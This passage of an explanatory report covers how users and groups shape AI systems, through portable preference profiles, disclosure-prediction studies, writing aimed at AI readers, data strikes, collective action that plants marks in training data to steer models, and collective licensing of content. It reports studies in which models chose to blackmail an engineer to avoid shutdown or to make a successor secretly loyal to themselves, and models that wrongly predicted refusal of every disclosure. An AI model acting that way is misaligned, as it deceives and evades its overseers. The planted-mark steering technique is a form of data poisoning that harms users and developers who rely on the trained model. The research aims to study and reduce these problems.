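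In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of the judgement that the router needs. They asked 169 people about 60 situations in which somebody passes on sensitive information, such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each person rated about ten situations. For each situation, they answered yes or no to whether they were comfortable with each of nine versions of the disclosure, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. This produced 14,850 answers.

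About half of all the answers were yes. People accepted 74% of the vaguest, anonymous versions and 29% of the most detailed versions that identified the person. A single rule for everyone would therefore go against what many of these people want.

The researchers then asked 12 language models to predict one person's nine answers in a new situation. In one test the models knew nothing about the person. In others they saw the person's answers in up to six earlier situations, sometimes with the full text and sometimes as bare yeses and noes. These are some of the results with six earlier situations:

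| Model | No history | Yes/no answers only | Answers with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 65.9% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6% | 66.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.7% | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 53.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 51.9% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. A short history helped every model in the table when it came with the text, and the best models gained more than ten percentage points. This supports the idea of a profile. But GPT-5.4 still got more than one answer in four wrong, which is a high error rate for software that decides what to tell a hotel about a guest.

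In 433 cases, a model got all nine answers wrong. In 261 of these, it predicted only refusals when the person had accepted everything, which is annoying but safe for privacy. With the coach, for example, GPT-5.4 reasoned that professional confidentiality ruled out every version, though the participant was comfortable with all of them. In another 64, the model predicted only consent when the person had refused everything, which would have leaked information. Giving models a personal history didn't reliably make them safer. For the vaguer anonymous versions, it often increased the rate at which they wrongly predicted consent. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds on all nine versions when given a history.

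The situations were hypothetical, came from one session, and all involved sharing that breaks ordinary privacy norms, so everyday requests may be easier. Newer models have replaced those tested and may do better. But predicting an answer is easier than acting on it. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research, PrivacyLens, which showed that models could recognise a privacy norm and still break it when carrying out a task.

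CIDER also tested inference from past choices, whereas HCP relies mainly on what people write down. An explicit rule such as "never give my clients' names to a hotel" leaves an assistant less to infer. But Guo and colleagues argue that people find such boundaries hard to put into words because they form them through experience. The illustrator, for example, may not realize she objects to giving a hotel her clients' names until an agent has done it.

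### When agents bargain for their users

When two agents negotiate, an agent that doesn't know what to withhold can cost its user money. Suppose the illustrator would pay up to €150 for a hotel room and the hotel would accept as little as €90. Both would accept any price in that range, so the agents are bargaining over €60. If her agent reads her limit in the profile and reveals it, the hotel's agent can hold out for close to €150. Leaving the budget out of the profile would prevent this, but then her agent wouldn't know which prices to refuse.

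The illustrator's results probably depend on which model acts for her. In CIDER, GPT-5.4 predicted people's disclosure choices almost 15 percentage points better than Llama 3.1 8B did from the same history. CIDER didn't involve bargaining, so it can't show how many euros a weaker model would cost its user. Loyal Agents includes research on agents that negotiate with each other in consumer markets, titled "The automated but risky game". A portable profile can't remove this inequality, because an illustrator who moves to a cheaper assistant keeps her preferences but loses the stronger model.

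*Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on how to represent users to AI systems, is more optimistic about such dealings. It argues that the other side also gains when an agent knows its user well, because the agent will make the decisions the user would have made. This is convincing for the choice of room, because a hotel doesn't want a guest who cancels on discovering that there is no lift. The argument is much less convincing for the price, where every euro the illustrator saves comes out of the hotel's income.

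### A full profile is useful to manipulators too

An agent that knows someone's circumstances can both help and persuade them better. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested two kinds of personalization in AI advice separately, adapting the conversation's style and fitting the arguments to the person's circumstances, while keeping the recommendation and evidence the same. When the AI fitted its arguments to people's circumstances, the share who reconsidered their decision rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of greater movement towards the AI's recommendation roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). The researchers detected no change in how much people trusted or liked the AI, or in how correct they thought it was. Participants did report being influenced more, so a company that measured only trust, liking and perceived correctness would miss an effect that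 its users had noticed.

The usual safeguard is to disclose less. In the Global Memory Workshop's design, each service gets only the parts of a profile it needs for a particular task, and only for a limited time. This helps keep a shop from looking through someone's anxieties, but it helps less against an agent that misuses entries it has good reason to read, because those entries describe the circumstances that make an argument persuasive. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends making the AI's goals and its use of personal information visible, and measuring changes in people's decisions as well as their satisfaction. It also questions whether awareness alone is enough.

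Removing details doesn't always hide them either. The illustrator's travel agent received "no food containing peanuts", from which anyone can guess the allergy. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) lists this kind of inference as one of four ways personalised systems leak information. The other three are access to the data, the system's behaviour and the combination of several pieces of information. A company could truthfully promise that its model has not memorised anyone's data while the product built around the model still exposed that data.

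Some researchers would keep the profile in a place the user controls. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) favours a personal data environment that only the user can enter, where the user installs applications to work on the data. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) likewise warns that giving years of personal records to a company's cloud model would concentrate data in a new place, and calls for better open models. CIDER shows that this approach currently has a drawback, because small models that can run on a person's own device were worse at judging disclosures, and the stronger ones usually require sending the data to a company. The Global Memory Workshop suggests a compromise in which a local model handles sensitive material and consults a larger one only with explicit permission.

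### Old and contradictory entries

People's preferences change, and a portable profile carries outdated ones to every assistant that uses it. The illustrator might have written "cheapest option always" as a student and forgotten it. Her entries can also conflict with her behaviour, as when she asks for no sugary food but orders cake every Friday. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* leaves open how a system should reconcile what people say, what they do and what software infers about them. It suggests replacing the fixed profile with an "intent layer" that also holds temporary goals, short-term exclusions and limits on what an assistant may do. An entry for a three-week diet could then expire automatically.

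The Global Memory Workshop proposes storing a source, a date and a level of confidence with each entry, separating what the user declared from what a model inferred, and letting the user correct both. With these labels, an assistant could follow the stated rule about sugar and ask about the cake instead of silently dropping the rule. Labels don't guarantee accuracy, though. The report's sample vaccination record was last updated on 2 February 2026 but lists a flu vaccination on 12 October 2026. Checking the dates would catch that mistake, but it wouldn't show whether someone still wants the cheapest option.

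### Why would a company open its memory?

The Global Memory Workshop concedes that the companies best able to build detailed profiles gain the most from keeping people's data where it is. A company still has reason to offer an import button, because importing memories wins customers from competitors. But a live profile outside the company's control would make it as easy for those customers to leave as it was to join.

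Supporters have two main replies. Shah and colleagues argue that lower switching costs would make the market more competitive. This gives users and new companies a reason to want HCP, but gives the market leaders a reason to resist it. How far competition then leads to systems that suit users depends on further conditions, which Collina and colleagues have modelled. The other reply is that demand has changed. Solid, a project by the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, has long promoted personal data stores. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that these stores never had mainstream demand, and that assistants now create that demand because they need a lot of personal context to be useful.

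Demand was only part of Solid's difficulty. The Global Memory Workshop also cites the trouble of running one's own storage and the small number of applications that supported Solid. HCP could also have too few supporting applications, since companies have little reason to read profiles that hardly anyone has written, and people have little reason to write one until assistants read it. The workshop proposes starting with open standards and trials in schools and clinics, where a child who changes school or doctor would benefit immediately. It also considers federal privacy law a prerequisite. Moure and colleagues see open protocols as a way to keep AI monopolies from becoming entrenched.

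### The agent can still ignore what it reads

Even if the profile is perfect, the travel agent might never read it, or might read "ask me before spending money" and buy the ticket anyway. Assistants can also easily miss relevant facts that a person mentioned in another context. For example, a kidney condition mentioned in a chat about football matters when the person later asks about diets.

The Global Memory Workshop argues that trust must rest on controls the system can enforce and audit, not on voluntary compliance by whoever receives the data. Its controls meet this standard for reading, since an agent without a token gets nothing and the log shows the illustrator which agent read which entry and when. But they don't govern what an agent does after reading. The log can prove that the travel agent read her instruction about money, which would help in a complaint, but it can't stop the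 purchase. A payment service that releases money only after she approves would be a firmer safeguard, because it works even if the agent has misunderstood her.

MyTerms would add a signed contract to the evidence, so a company that broke its promise about her data could face a claim for breach, though she would still have to discover the breach. Neither system prevents a company from building its own profile of her from what she clicks and buys. *Beyond Recall* accepts this limit and defends the user-held profile as an authorised version that people can set against the crude ones others make.

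## Can people influence many models through the text and data they produce?

A portable profile has no effect until a company builds an assistant that reads it. Public text avoids this problem because developers already copy it in bulk to train their models. If the illustrator publishes an essay arguing that image generators should refuse to imitate living artists, many developers' crawlers may collect it without the developers first having to adopt a format or join a registry.

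She does have to let the crawlers in. If she refuses training for her whole website, she keeps her essay out along with her drawings. With the policy token, she could refuse training everywhere except the folder that holds her essays.

People can also agree with others on what their data should look like, or stop supplying it. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Leverage* that both tactics give the public leverage over technology companies, because many lucrative products depend on the public's data.

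### Writing for AI readers

Cowen (2025), in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, advises all writers, even people who only post on social media, to treat AI systems as part of their audience. Cowen, an economist and blogger, thinks writers can teach models facts and persuade them of opinions. His main reason, quoted in *The Bots Are Reading Along*, is that persuading the models "even a smidgen" makes a writer more influential, since he uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects many more people to do the same. He also suggests that future readers could talk with a model of how a forgotten author thought, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025).

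The blogger Scott Alexander is more doubtful. His Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs* separates three aims: passing on knowledge, presenting arguments in the hope that AIs come to believe them, and leaving enough text for an AI to simulate the author. Only the second involves telling AI systems what one wants. Alexander reports that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own old posts. This is plausible for subjects few others have written about, but an opinion on a popular subject competes with far more writing by other people. A model can also describe an argument accurately without acting on it, so the illustrator's essay might teach a model what artists think without making it refuse anything.

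### Do documents about AI change how models behave?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models that differed only in the AI-related text they learned from. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented articles, papers and stories about AI systems in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

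The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one question, an AI system designing its successor could make it follow the developer's goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents dealt with the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not with the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

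| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is the most relevant result for ordinary writers. Journalists, novelists and safety researchers wrote the removed text without coordinating, and together they made the model noticeably worse. But the filter flagged over 9% of the main training data, so this effect came from an enormous amount of writing.

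Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe, which could have removed the differences. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples then chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Bad examples had a lasting effect when they were added only near the end of training, but not when they were spread throughout it. The models were small by current standards, and the test, picking one of two written options, is much simpler than working as an agent.

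Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that where safety training had gaps, Claude behaved like the AI characters in its original training text, including science fiction. They therefore trained it on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, training on stories alone also helped, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

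Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples worked better when they included reasons. When they trained Claude on conversations in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The conversations were written for training, so the result may not carry over to web pages. If it does, the illustrator would do better to explain why imitation harms artists than to just state a rule.

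In both experiments the researchers chose the documents and how much of them to use, which outside writers can't do. The best model in the table received about 5.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of good examples. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day produces roughly half a million tokens a year, so about 11,000 people would have to write only such examples for a year. If the effect depends on the examples' share of the training text, a model trained on 20 times as much text would need about 220,000 people. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount would be enough.

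### How a small group can steer a model

A group may need far less data if its members act together toward a narrower goal. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) imagine people who supply data to a company that trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Group members add the same unusual mark to their data and label it with the category they want. They succeed if the trained model then puts marked items in that category.

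*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the lower bound on their success for a company whose model learns the patterns in its data perfectly:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

- **α** (alpha) is the group's share of the people supplying data.
- **ξ** (xi) is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark.
- **S(α)** is the probability that the model puts a marked item in the category the group wants.

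The bound follows because such a model gives each item the most common category among matching training examples. The group's marked examples make up a fraction α of all the data, and everyone else's make up (1 − α) × ξ. The group can fail only on marked items where the others' examples match or outnumber its own. It therefore competes mainly with the few other people who happen to use the same mark.

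Suppose 125 people in a population of 25,000 form a group, so α is 0.5%, and one in 10,000 ordinary items carries the mark. Then (0.995 / 0.005) × 0.0001 is about 0.02, so the group succeeds at least 98% of the time. If one in 1,000 ordinary items carries the mark, the guarantee falls to about 80%, and at one in 200 it falls to nearly zero.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, with a small language model that labelled each résumé with IT skills. They planted a rare character in some résumés and changed those résumés' labels. Across more than 2,000 training runs, they could consistently steer the model by altering under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés in the target category, and even then they could not reliably make that category the model's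 first choice. Models that had trained for longer were easier to steer.

Music fans could do something similar. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes experiments with a large model that recommends songs to continue a playlist. When many people added the same song to their playlists, the model recommended it more often, but changing one playlist had little effect.

These groups wanted a model to treat particular items differently. Changing its behaviour towards everyone is harder to organise, because people who stay out benefit too. Hardt and colleagues suppose that members receive S(α) minus *c*, the burden of joining, while outsiders receive a fraction γ (gamma) of S(α). Joining is then worthwhile only if S(α) exceeds c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders receive half the benefit, people have a reason to join once S(α) passes 0.4. If outsiders receive 90%, S(α) would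 have to pass 2, which is impossible for a probability. If a campaign made chatbots franker with everybody, outsiders would receive the whole benefit, so nobody would join out of self-interest alone.

### Groups that get in each other's way

Several groups may try to influence the same model without knowing about one another. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that used different characters and wanted different job categories. A group's success rate could fall from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when the other group acted too. In one case the model's tokenizer, which splits text into units, treated two unfamiliar characters as identical, so the groups were using the same signal for different purposes. With another pair of characters, which already appeared occasionally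 in the résumés, the groups helped each other.

Different AI developers use different tokenizers, so two marks that stay separate in one model might clash in another. A group's share of the data also varies from one developer to the next. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows that members can pool their data to estimate how well a strategy will work, and that larger platforms may be more vulnerable because larger groups can make better estimates. But a group that wanted the same result from 50 developers might need a separate estimate for each. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), which presents itself as the first theory of how several groups act on the same system, examines how the groups' sizes and the similarity of their goals affect the outcome.

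### How many people does a data strike need?

In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data to make a company's product worse, but they can keep using the product. Organisers can also threaten a strike to win concessions. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against film recommendation systems and measured how much of personalization's advantage over ranking films by average rating was lost.

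| Result of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of benefit across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Loss of benefit for people who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

On the larger system, most of the damage therefore fell on the strikers, who no longer got personal recommendations. About 77% of users would have had to strike to harm the others as much as a 30% strike did on the smaller system. Even a 30% strike is ambitious, since surveys cited by Vincent and colleagues found that only 28% to 35% of consumers had ever boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. A group with shared tastes can do more harm to other users who have those tastes. When half the women on the smaller system went on strike, the other women lost about four times as much recommendation quality as the men.

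Strikes against language models look harder still. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares small models trained with and without the websites that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. Leaving out those sites removed 8% of the text, but the average score on ten general tests was 42.8% without them and 42.5% with them. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well left the score at 42.6%. One reason for the small effect is that other sites republish news articles, so a newspaper can't withdraw every copy.

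Specialist publishers have more leverage. When medical publishers refused to allow training on their sites, models lost a noticeable amount of medical knowledge, and models trained without the refusing sites were also worse at recognising deliberately misleading claims. A few medical publishers might therefore reduce a model's knowledge more than a thousand newspapers would, although newspapers have more leverage over chatbots that report current news.

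Giving data to a competitor can work better than withholding it. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated users who copied their data from a large company to a small one. When 20% of users did this, the small company got at least 80% of the way from a basic system to the large company's performance on all four tasks tested, two in recommendation and two in classification. Deleting the data from the large company as well made little difference. Each contribution helps a company with almost no data much more than a deletion hurts a company with plenty. Illustrators could likewise offer their drawings to a developer that promises not to imitate living artists, if such a developer exists.

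### Filters, delays and the advantage of volume

People can publish text without developers' agreement, but developers decide what to keep in their training data. Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI from theirs, and a developer could remove the illustrator's essay just as easily. A developer that knew about a group's mark could also search for it.

Developers can also outweigh the public with synthetic data, text that AI models write for training. Kutasov and colleagues made clear progress with 14 million tokens of generated stories, which would take one person writing 1,000 words a day almost 30 years. They could also add the stories after the main training, and Tice and colleagues found that documents added late had a larger immediate effect. A campaign that persuaded one developer to add such stories would probably change its model more than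 writing essays for years.

Even when a developer keeps a text in its training data, the text may take a long time to have any effect. The models in *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, had finished their main training before Anthropic published its 2025 study of blackmail, so that training couldn't have included the study. A chatbot can fetch a new essay within hours of publication, but the essay then affects only the answers it is fetched for.

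The author gets no confirmation that the text had an effect, either. If a new image generator refuses to copy living artists, the illustrator can't tell whether her essay contributed or the developer was worried about lawsuits. Freelancers who mark their résumés can see how the platform labels them, but they have to compare those labels with the ones on unmarked résumés to tell whether the marks made a difference. Even then, another group may be influencing the same labels.

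This channel favours whoever publishes most. Tice and colleagues used AI models to write almost 15 million documents, and a government or a company with something to sell could also pay for text on that scale. The researchers acknowledge that people with bad intentions could use any method of shaping a model's values. In their experiment, bad examples had a much smaller effect than good ones, but they didn't test propaganda or advertising, so the result offers little reassurance about either. Filtering out mass-produced text would help, but a filter may not be able to tell a paid campaign from 10,000 citizens who have posted the same petition.

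## What can groups win by bargaining with AI companies?

A group that bargains with an AI company can ask for a binding promise and offer something in return, such as access to its members' work. Writing an essay that ends up in a model's training text gives the author no say over what the developer does next. Hollywood's writers and actors and Denmark's newspapers have tried bargaining, and so have several collecting societies, which license copyrighted work for their members. Groups have won money, consent rules and notice requirements, but mostly from film studios, search companies and smaller AI companies. The developers of the best-known chatbots have mainly dealt with publishers one at a time.

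### Why competing publishers get low prices

A newspaper may spend weeks on an investigation, but a second copy of the article costs almost nothing to make. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives this as the reason information is hard to sell. Competing sellers undercut one another until the price approaches the near-zero cost of making another copy. Producers have usually earned a return only where something such as copyright, secrecy or a monopoly limited competition, or where governments paid for the work.

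Vincent and colleagues expect AI to weaken copyright in particular, because a model can extract the facts and ideas in a text, and copyright doesn't protect those. More of the value of public information would then go to whoever has the capital to exploit it on a large scale, and everyone else would have less reason to produce it.

Suppose ten newspapers cover the same region, and a developer wants their archives for a chatbot. Any one archive would earn the developer €1 million. Each further archive would add only €10,000, because the papers mostly report the same events. All ten together are therefore worth €1,090,000.

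| How the newspapers sell | Developer pays | Each newspaper receives |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | €100,000 | €10,000 |
| Together, all ten or none | €545,000 | €54,500 |
| One alone for €200,000, then the other nine together | €245,000 | €200,000 for the first, €5,000 for each of the others |

If ten newspapers sell their archives to an AI developer separately, none can charge more than €10,000, because the developer would lose only that much by dropping one archive and keeping the other nine. If the archives were identical, the price would fall to the cost of copying. If a representative offers all ten or none, the developer has to choose between archives worth €1,090,000 to it and nothing. If the two sides split that gain equally, each newspaper receives more than five times what it could charge alone.

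The example assumes that the developer can't get the same news elsewhere or legally copy it without permission. Otherwise the representative has little to withhold. As with data strikes, this is a bigger problem for training than for answers about current news. Vincent and colleagues also advise groups to close "backdoor access", so that developers can't just take what the group is trying to sell.

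They want bargaining to cover more than price. A representative could restrict what a developer builds with the material or require reports on its use. Ordinary chatbot users could also pool their conversation records and let a trusted organisation, often called a data union, negotiate over them. Like the newspapers, a data union would need something to withhold. Its members would need to be able to turn off training on their chats or switch chatbots, and enough of them would have to do so together.

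### Would regulation or open models work better?

Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives and reject both. One is for governments to regulate AI companies directly. They object that the companies have a lot of political influence, that laws are slow to change and that countries would struggle to coordinate. They also doubt that regulation alone would give anyone a reason to produce local information.

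Some of these objections apply to bargaining too. Their plan needs governments to protect joint bargaining from competition law, and a company that can block an AI law can also lobby against that protection. Bargaining isn't reliably faster either. Denmark's publishers have negotiated as one body since 2021 and still have no agreement with OpenAI. Their point about local information is more persuasive. Requiring safety tests for chatbots won't fund reporters to attend council meetings. A tax on AI companies could, but then the government would decide which newsrooms received the money.

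The other alternative is open AI, where anyone can download and run capable models. Vincent and colleagues answer that the most advanced models may stay ahead of the open ones, and that profiting from an open model still takes capital. The first answer depends on the size of the gap, but the second would hold even without one. A local newspaper and a large technology company can download the same model, but only the company can afford to serve it to millions of people. Making a model open also doesn't get the newspaper paid for its articles.

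### Really Simple Licensing and its collective

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) is trying to represent publishers worldwide. Until November 2026 it was called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing, the format it helped develop.

With RSL, a site can offer its content for free or ask for a fee each time a crawler fetches it, according to Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing*. The RSL Collective also promotes "pay-per-output" royalties, which a developer owes when its AI uses the content to produce an answer. When it released version 1.0, the RSL Collective (2025) explained that sites with noncommercial material can ask for money or contributions in kind. A site can also stay in ordinary web search while reserving or licensing the rights to use its content for both AI training and AI summaries, according to the RSL Collective's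 *Written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament. This is close to the choice Cooper wanted from Google and Microsoft.

Publishing these terms doesn't make anyone pay. The collective is meant to add bargaining power, and it works in four steps, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University:

1. A publisher posts an RSL file and declares in it that it is joining the collective.
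2. The collective offers AI companies a blanket licence, which covers all members' content for a single price.
3. Members can take particular content out of the licence, or refuse a licence to a particular company.
4. The collective gathers the fees and divides them among the members.

The RSL Collective's membership has grown quickly. Its *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) lists Reddit, Yahoo, People Inc. and Medium among the first supporters. The Reuters Institute later counted about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian and the Associated Press, while the licensing plan was still inactive. By November 2026, more than 3,000 brands, content owners and platforms had joined, according to the launch announcement quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026).

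The same announcement named Yahoo as the first company to pay, for its AI answer service Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, declined to give the amount but said that the percentage rises with the licensee's revenue. This could let a start-up afford the same content as a much larger company. If the rate were 2% for a company earning €1 million and 10% for one earning €100 million (invented figures), the first would pay €20,000 and the second €10 million.

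Each publisher's share depends on how Scout uses its content and whether Scout credits it. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, quotes an example in which a publisher might earn less when Scout checks a fact against an article than when it displays detailed election results and credits the Associated Press. The illustrator could join through her own website, but she would probably earn very little because an answer service seldom needs her drawings.

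Yahoo is a weak test of the collective's bargaining power because it is a large publisher itself and had supported RSL since the launch in September 2025. As of mid-November 2026, no developer of a leading AI model appeared to have taken the licence. Guaglione also reports that the analytics firm Mather Economics estimates collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The firm based this range on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and a model of how training data improves AI. The range therefore reflects what the content might be worth to the two companies, and neither has offered to pay that much.

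### What groups have won so far

The main agreements differ a good deal in whom they protect and who has to comply:

| Agreement | Whom it covers | Who has to comply | What it secures besides money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild contract, 2023, renewed 2026 | Film and television writers | Studios and networks that signed | No compulsory use of AI tools, disclosure of AI material, notice of training licences |
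| SAG-AFTRA contract, 2023, renewed 2026 | Actors and background actors | Studios that signed | Consent rules for digital replicas, limits on synthetic performers |
| STIM music licence, 2025 | Songwriters and music publishers | AI music companies that buy it | Tracing of AI music back to the songs used |
| Copyright Clearance Center university licence, 2026 | Owners of text who take part | Universities that buy it | AI use stays inside the university |
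| Danish publishers' agreements | Almost the whole Danish news industry | Five search engines and ProRata | A chatbot that draws only on licensed content |
| Internet Licensing Collective, 2026 | Its members | Yahoo | Higher payments for credited use |
| Anthropic settlement, 2025 | Owners of about 480,000 books | Anthropic | Destruction of pirated copies |

#### Hollywood's writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America won its first AI terms in September 2023, in the deal that ended its 148-day strike (DLA Piper, 2023). Studios had to tell writers when they gave them AI-generated material, and could not force them to use AI tools (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). The strike cut off the supply of new scripts, which hurts a studio much faster than a data strike hurts a model that already exists.

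The renewal keeps these terms until May 2030 and adds one on training. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers. The guild can object at that meeting, but the term doesn't give it a veto over the licence.

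The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, obtained more detailed rules. Under its 2023 contract, a studio could use a digital replica, a computer-made copy of an actor's voice or likeness, to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that the new contract requires the actor's consent for productions that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. An actor who doesn't want his voice synthesised can then refuse a German dub made with a replica, provided the studio has signed the contract.

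The 2026 contract also closes some gaps in the old one. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and the contract makes clear that the same protections apply. Studios also may not use a replica during a strike if it requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without that rule, replicas could have weakened strikes, which are actors' main bargaining tool.

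Synthetic performers, which resemble no particular actor, were harder to regulate because there is nobody to ask for consent. The studios say they do not intend to give one a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. This is vague, but a studio must give notice and bargain with the union on a fixed schedule. An arbitrator can also award damages above what a human actor would have earned. More than 91% of the members who voted approved the contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

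The actors have the same kind of clause on training as the writers. According to the Association of Talent Agents, it applies only when a studio licenses performances to an unaffiliated company, for payment, to train a public, commercially available system. It doesn't cover a studio that trains a private tool on its own films, or a developer that copies the films without a licence.

#### Collecting societies

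Musicians have long relied on collecting societies, because no radio station could contact every songwriter. In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish society, launched a licence for training AI on music, with the start-up Songfox as its first customer. The licence requires software that traces AI-generated music back to the songs behind it, so songwriters have some way of checking how the developer used their work.

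For text, the Copyright Clearance Center (2026) announced that its annual licence for universities would cover uses such as prompting, summaries and chatbots. The rights are for internal use only, so a lecturer can have a chatbot summarise a licensed article for colleagues but can't offer that chatbot to the public. The licence binds the university but places no new duty on the company that trained the chatbot's model.

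#### News publishers

Denmark has gone furthest in uniting its press. Its publishers' organisation, DPCMO, represents almost every news company in the country, including the public broadcaster. The Reuters Institute reports that DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant for the snippets in their search results, though it still disagrees with Google about the price. DPCMO has also worked with the AI company ProRata on a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content.

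OpenAI has not signed a deal with DPCMO, which bargains for Danish publishers. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google, which makes Gemini, do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay. OpenAI has made deals with publishers in many other European countries, so by bargaining together, Danish publishers have so far gone without whatever they might have earned from separate deals. In February 2026 DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn.

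Another group, SPUR, develops common standards for tracking AI use and for licensing, but leaves its members free to make their own deals. The BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian were among its founders, and the New York Times and the Economist joined in October 2026. SPUR has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). If SPUR succeeds, a small newspaper could start from terms that larger ones have already worked out, but it would still negotiate the price alone.

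#### The Anthropic settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The lawsuit was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The result resembles collective bargaining, but people join differently. Actors benefit from the union's contract only if they work under it, whereas authors who owned rights in an eligible book were included unless they opted out.

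The authors had leverage because US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies. For 480,000 books, that could in theory have cost Anthropic $72 billion. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. It covers only books that met conditions on registration with the US Copyright Office, which excludes many authors whose work Anthropic had also downloaded.

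Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the authors gained no control over future training. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use and that keeping a pirated library was not. A novelist who objects to training itself could therefore receive $3,000, and Anthropic may still train its next model on a copy of the novel that it has bought. The settlement also left other developers free to fight their own cases.

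### Joint selling and competition law

When the ten newspapers agree on a price, they usually break competition law. Like a cartel of cement makers, they raise the price by removing the buyer's alternatives. Vincent and colleagues consider this legal risk perhaps the most basic obstacle to bargaining, because producers may be afraid to organise. They concede that organised labour could form a harmful cartel, but think that AI companies' power justifies an exception.

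American law already makes exceptions for some groups. Labour law protects employees who act together, so unions, including those of Hollywood's writers and actors, can bargain over wages. The illustrator generally can't rely on this protection because she is self-employed. Collecting societies have a different defence. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that a blanket licence for music was not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no single songwriter could sell access to millions of songs and partly because songwriters could still license their own work directly.

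A publishers' collective can copy this model, but its members' freedom to sell directly is also a weakness. In the table of ten newspapers, one paper leaves the group and sells its archive for €200,000. The developer then has most of the news it needs, so the other nine archives add only €90,000 in value, and each of the nine papers receives €5,000 even if they stay united. Every newspaper can foresee this and has a reason to leave first. If they all leave, they are back to €10,000 each.

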